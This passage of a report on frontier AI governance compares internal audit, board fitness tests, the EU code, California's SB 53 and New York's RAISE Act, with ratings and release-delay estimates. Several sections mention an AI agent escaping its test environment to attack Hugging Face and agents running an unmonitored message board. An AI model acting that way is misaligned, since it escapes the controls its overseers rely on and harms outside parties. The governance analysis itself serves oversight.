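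Gomez and colleagues favour a head of audit who works for the company and brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can stay with the head of audit, while the specialists rely on answers to their questions. The research organisation METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in much the same way. This arrangement protects secrets, but the reviewers have to trust the company's answers, a difficulty directors already have.

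### One risk and three lines of responsibility

Internal audit is the third line in the three-lines model, which is especially popular in finance. The first line is the people who make the products and manage their risks. The second line is specialists who help and monitor the first line and challenge its decisions.

Suppose an AI agent could escape its test environment and attack another company. The researchers who run the test are the first line of defence. They build the isolated environment, decide what the agent can access, and can stop the test. A separate risk team is the second line. It sets a rule that any unauthorised internet access stops the test, records every breach, and challenges the researchers if they want to continue.

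Internal audit checks how staff handle alerts and doesn't watch the agents itself. Auditors might pick 20 alerts from the past six months and check who read each one, how long they took to respond, and whether the breach is on the risk team's list. If five breaches are missing, the auditors tell the board's risk committee, which can order the chief executive to fix the reporting or stop the tests.

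A second line that kept a single list of warnings would probably have connected the ones OpenAI's staff saw in May, June and July 2026. Internal audit would have been too slow to act on the alert of June 27, since the attack on Hugging Face came only two weeks later. But an audit that spring might have found that OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover these tests.

The first and second lines of defense are hard to keep separate in a company where few people understand the technology. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer both approved decisions to train or release models and oversaw the company's compliance with its own policy. An officer who does both jobs has to challenge decisions he or she helped to make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* could not determine which of the two lines the post belonged to.

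The model also calls for a board committee to receive the auditors' reports, like the one OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires, but it does not require the committee's members to be able to understand those reports.

### Directors' qualifications and fitness tests

Only a few proposals specify what directors should know. Fan and Nguyen's proposal would put three AI safety experts on a board committee, and Boeing's settlement required a director with a background in aerospace or safety. A person meets such conditions through their career before appointment, so meeting them does not establish whether the person is good at the job or whether the board as a whole can cover all of its work.

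Bank regulators go further. The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the eurozone's largest banks, assesses each director's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time. It also assesses whether the board as a whole has the right knowledge. According to its guide to these assessments, it normally expects a chief executive to have ten years of recent experience in banking or finance, and an ordinary outside director to have three years in senior management. Candidates with less experience can still pass after a closer review.

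In Britain, regulators must approve the people who hold a bank's most senior posts, judging their honesty, competence and financial soundness. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in an area they run, regulators can punish them for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The United States has no equivalent for most banks, since its regulators vet new directors in advance mainly at banks that are already in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could tell its board that it lacked risk management experience only after the directors had joined.

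A fitness test for AI developers could not simply copy the years-of-experience requirement. Hardly anyone has spent ten years testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and those with the longest records have mostly worked for the companies they would be supervising. The collective part of the European test would transfer better. A board could pass if one director could judge a safety test, another knew computer security and a third had run a large organisation.

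The regulator would need its own experts to apply such a test. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the chapter's drafting supported a call for 100 staff in the EU's AI safety unit. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

The studies of bank boards suggest that competence would not guarantee caution. A fitness test would not screen out a director who understood a safety report and wanted to release the model anyway. The British rules partly address this by holding individuals accountable for what happens in their area.

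### What the EU asks for

The most detailed official standard is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The drafters expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies, though they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold.

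The AI Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's access to the market.

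Commitment 8 of the code requires signatories to "clearly define responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models" at every level of the company, including directors and managers. The code describes an arrangement that would normally satisfy this requirement and that closely follows the three-lines model.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Place in the three-lines model |
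|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | First line |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Second line |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Third line |

A small company can assign the oversight to a single director. Larger companies may choose a different structure if it suits them, so the code does not strictly require any company to have an internal audit unit.

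The code covers independence in much more detail than competence. It requires the executives responsible for the risks to be "suitable" but sets no test for suitability, and it requires no particular knowledge of the directors who oversee them. A committee of financiers could meet the oversight requirement as easily as a committee of safety researchers.

The code's rule on resources requires boards and executives to make sure that everyone with one of these responsibilities has enough people, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". A company whose safety committee had no staff would struggle to show that it met this rule. The code also calls for a healthy attitude to risk, and one suggested sign is an anonymous survey in which employees say they feel comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey at OpenAI would help to settle whether the dismissals of October 2026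 frightened the safety staff, as three of the people dismissed have claimed.

### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53, a law written by State Senator Scott Wiener, took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the new law as a shift from telling companies how to operate to making them disclose what they do.

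The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on large frontier developers. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe several things, including "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that companies must document their governance structures and may redact trade secrets and security details.

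The law lets each company choose its own governance, then requires the company to follow what it chose. A developer that promised a review by an expert board committee would break the law if it skipped the review. Because promising less means fewer legal obligations, companies have a reason to write vague frameworks. Critics had complained about vagueness before the law existed.

The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, depending on severity, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. OpenAI reportedly spent about that much on Sora every day. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also removed the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models used only inside the company. The state receives confidential summaries of these assessments instead, so the public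 might learn nothing from them about a research model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the act now follows California's law closely but differs on incidents, ownership disclosure, penalties and supervision. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks.

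The California and New York laws both apply to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. The heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reported as part of the agreed amendments. Law firms differ slightly in how they describe New York's penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, the same as California's, while Cooley lists penalties among the differences between the two laws. Both could be right if, for example, New York punishes repeated violations more heavily.

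The most promising difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write and enforce rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department supervises banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity regulation requires their boards to understand the subject well enough to oversee it, with the help of advisers if necessary. A similar rule on AI safety would be the first real test of competence for a frontier developer's directors. It is uncertain whether the act allows the department to write such a rule, since the statute concentrates on publishing and following a framework.

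### OpenAI's answer to these laws

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of a longer document for the EU. It accompanies the older *Preparedness Framework* but also covers much smaller disasters, such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

OpenAI's framework has a very short section on who is responsible for risk. OpenAI's American operating company is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for it in the EU. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. When OpenAI makes a material change to the framework, it presents the change to the Irish board and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, and publishes its reasons within 30 days. It reviews the whole framework at least once a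 year.

This probably satisfies California, which requires only a description. It is harder to tell whether it satisfies the EU, because the document mentions legal and compliance reviews but names no internal audit unit and gives no names or qualifications for the Irish directors. OpenAI may have put those details in the longer version. Even so, it is odd for the board of an Irish subsidiary to oversee models built in San Francisco. Its members might be able to stop a launch in Europe, but they are even further from the people running the tests than the parent company's directors.

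OpenAI's framework lists the head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. By August, OpenAI had reportedly spread the preparedness team's work across other teams. A published framework can go out of date within a few months.

The framework describes a plan under which staff and automated monitors report possible safety incidents, and response teams investigate and escalate them. OpenAI published it in the same month that its staff first saw the agents' message board, yet that information did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. The plan may not have applied to that research model, because the framework covers only some internal uses of models. If it did apply, it made little difference.

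### How a rating turns governance into a number

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each developer's policy on 65 criteria, from 0% to 100%. Governance makes up a quarter of the total score. Within governance, decision-making counts for 25%; advice and challenge, audit, and oversight for 20% each; risk culture for 10%; and transparency for 5%.

The oversight score gives equal weight to two criteria: whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk, and whether any body outside the board does. OpenAI scored 90% on the first for its Safety and Security Committee and 0% on the second, which gives 45% overall. Anthropic scored 25% for its board and 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gives 50%.

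Anthropic therefore scores slightly higher on oversight, although OpenAI's committee can halt a release and Anthropic's trust has no clear power to. The method gives credit for having two kinds of body, even if neither can stop a release. OpenAI's 45% for oversight adds 9 points to its governance score and just over 2 points to its overall score of 33%, so a company could abolish its safety committee with little effect on its ranking.

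These are the latest governance results for five leading developers:

| Developer | Decision-making | Advice and challenge | Audit | Oversight | All governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 39% | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 48% | 25% | 45% | 35% |
| xAI | 21% | 4% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| Meta | 30% | 21% | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 14% | 10% | 5% | 12% |

The median for all 12 companies was 20%. G42, of the United Arab Emirates, came second with 38%, but the study discloses that one of the organisations behind it had helped G42 write its policy. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would score 75%. The researchers suggest that good governance practices already exist but most developers have not adopted them, whereas methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

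The scores are somewhat out of date because they use Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and predate OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Ratings also depend heavily on what the raters choose to read. This study and AI Lab Watch, another rating project, both gave Google DeepMind 20% overall, but this study gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it 5%.

The study's criteria barely address competence. They call for "sufficient risk expertise" on the committee that advises management, but not on the board committee. If OpenAI replaced Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano with two people with no expertise in AI safety, its 45% score would not change. The researchers acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment exists, not how good it is.

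xAI's results show how far a document can be from the company's conduct. It scored 58% for risk culture, second only to Anthropic, partly because its policy promised to protect employees who report violations. Yet the company took weeks to stop Grok's fake nude photographs. A rating that tried to measure competence would need other evidence, such as how long a company takes to act on a warning, or how often its directors ask for more data and what they do with it. Most of that evidence is private.

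### Cost, speed and release dates

The estimates below are for a main model at a large developer. They are rough because they are based on the text of each standard and the few delays on record.

| Standard | Competence it demands | Likely effect on the release date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit on a regular schedule | Of the auditors | Usually none, but weeks or months if auditors find a serious flaw |
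| An audit before every release | Of the auditors | Up to 6 to 8 weeks |
| A board risk committee | None | From nothing to a few weeks |
| AI safety experts on the board | Of some directors | None directly |
| A fitness test for directors | Of all directors | None directly, though appointments take longer |
| EU code | Executives must be "suitable" | Up to 2 weeks for a company's first framework, then little |
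| SB 53 | None | A few days at most |
| RAISE Act | None so far | A few days at most, unless the regulator adds rules |

The objection that governance slows product releases is strongest for internal audit. Schuett concedes that auditors could seem "annoying, distracting, and bureaucratic" to executives and researchers. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. The board might then have ordered an investigation and a repeat of the tests, which could have delayed the release by more weeks or months.

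He replies that rushing is also expensive. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weaker than it looks, because an audit of risk management might well have missed a factual error in a demonstration. A better reply is that serious findings should be fairly rare. If auditors held up one launch in ten by six weeks, the average delay across all launches would be about four days.

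Auditing every model before release would slow releases considerably. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a rapid review takes 6 to 8 weeks, most of the roughly 67 days between OpenAI's main models. Under the usual alternative, auditing high-risk areas once a year, OpenAI would release about five main models between audits. The sensible compromise is to audit the controls that every model shares, such as monitoring and the power to stop a test, while development continues. A launch would then wait only if the auditors found a problem.

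Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's board committee shows that such a committee can delay releases, but no public record gives the length of the delays. Fitness tests would affect releases only indirectly. If a regulator took three months to approve a new head of risk, a company without a deputy might have nobody to sign off a model. Silicon Valley Bank had a similar vacancy when it went without a chief risk officer for most of 2022.

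The EU code makes several allowances for speed. A developer must have its framework in place two weeks before it releases a model, but this causes no delay if it already has one. The developer must also finish a full risk assessment before release and give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by launch day. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company sends a shorter one without delay. The risk assessment takes much longer than the paperwork, but a careful developer would do most of it anyway. A company short of time could also launch in the United States first and in Europe later.

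California requires a report on each new model by the time of release, so a company can write it during the final tests. The law has had no visible effect on OpenAI's pace. Its main models came out an average of 72 days apart between February and December 2025, before the law took effect, and 68 days apart from then until November 2026. Too much else changed in 2026 for this to prove that the law causes no delay, but a delay of several weeks per model would probably have shown up in these averages.

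Industry groups opposed California's SB 53, while Anthropic supported it. In New York, Governor Hochul objected that the original bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Vague duties raise legal costs because lawyers have to prepare for several possible readings. The amendments partly address her objection by bringing the act closer to California's law, and OpenAI already uses one document for both California and the EU. The cost of complying in each additional jurisdiction should therefore fall, as long as lawmakers keep modeling their laws on existing ones.

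Small developers have a better case, since a chief risk officer and a head of audit would be a heavy expense for a company of 50 people. The EU code lets them combine some of these jobs, and the state laws apply their main duties only to companies with large revenues. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the salaries would be trivial. Finding suitable people would be harder, and hiring them could take them away from safety research that the companies also need.

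None of the governance laws seems to have delayed OpenAI as much as the training pauses it imposed on itself in 2026, mainly because the laws require companies to write down who is responsible but let the companies decide how much safety work those people must do before a launch.
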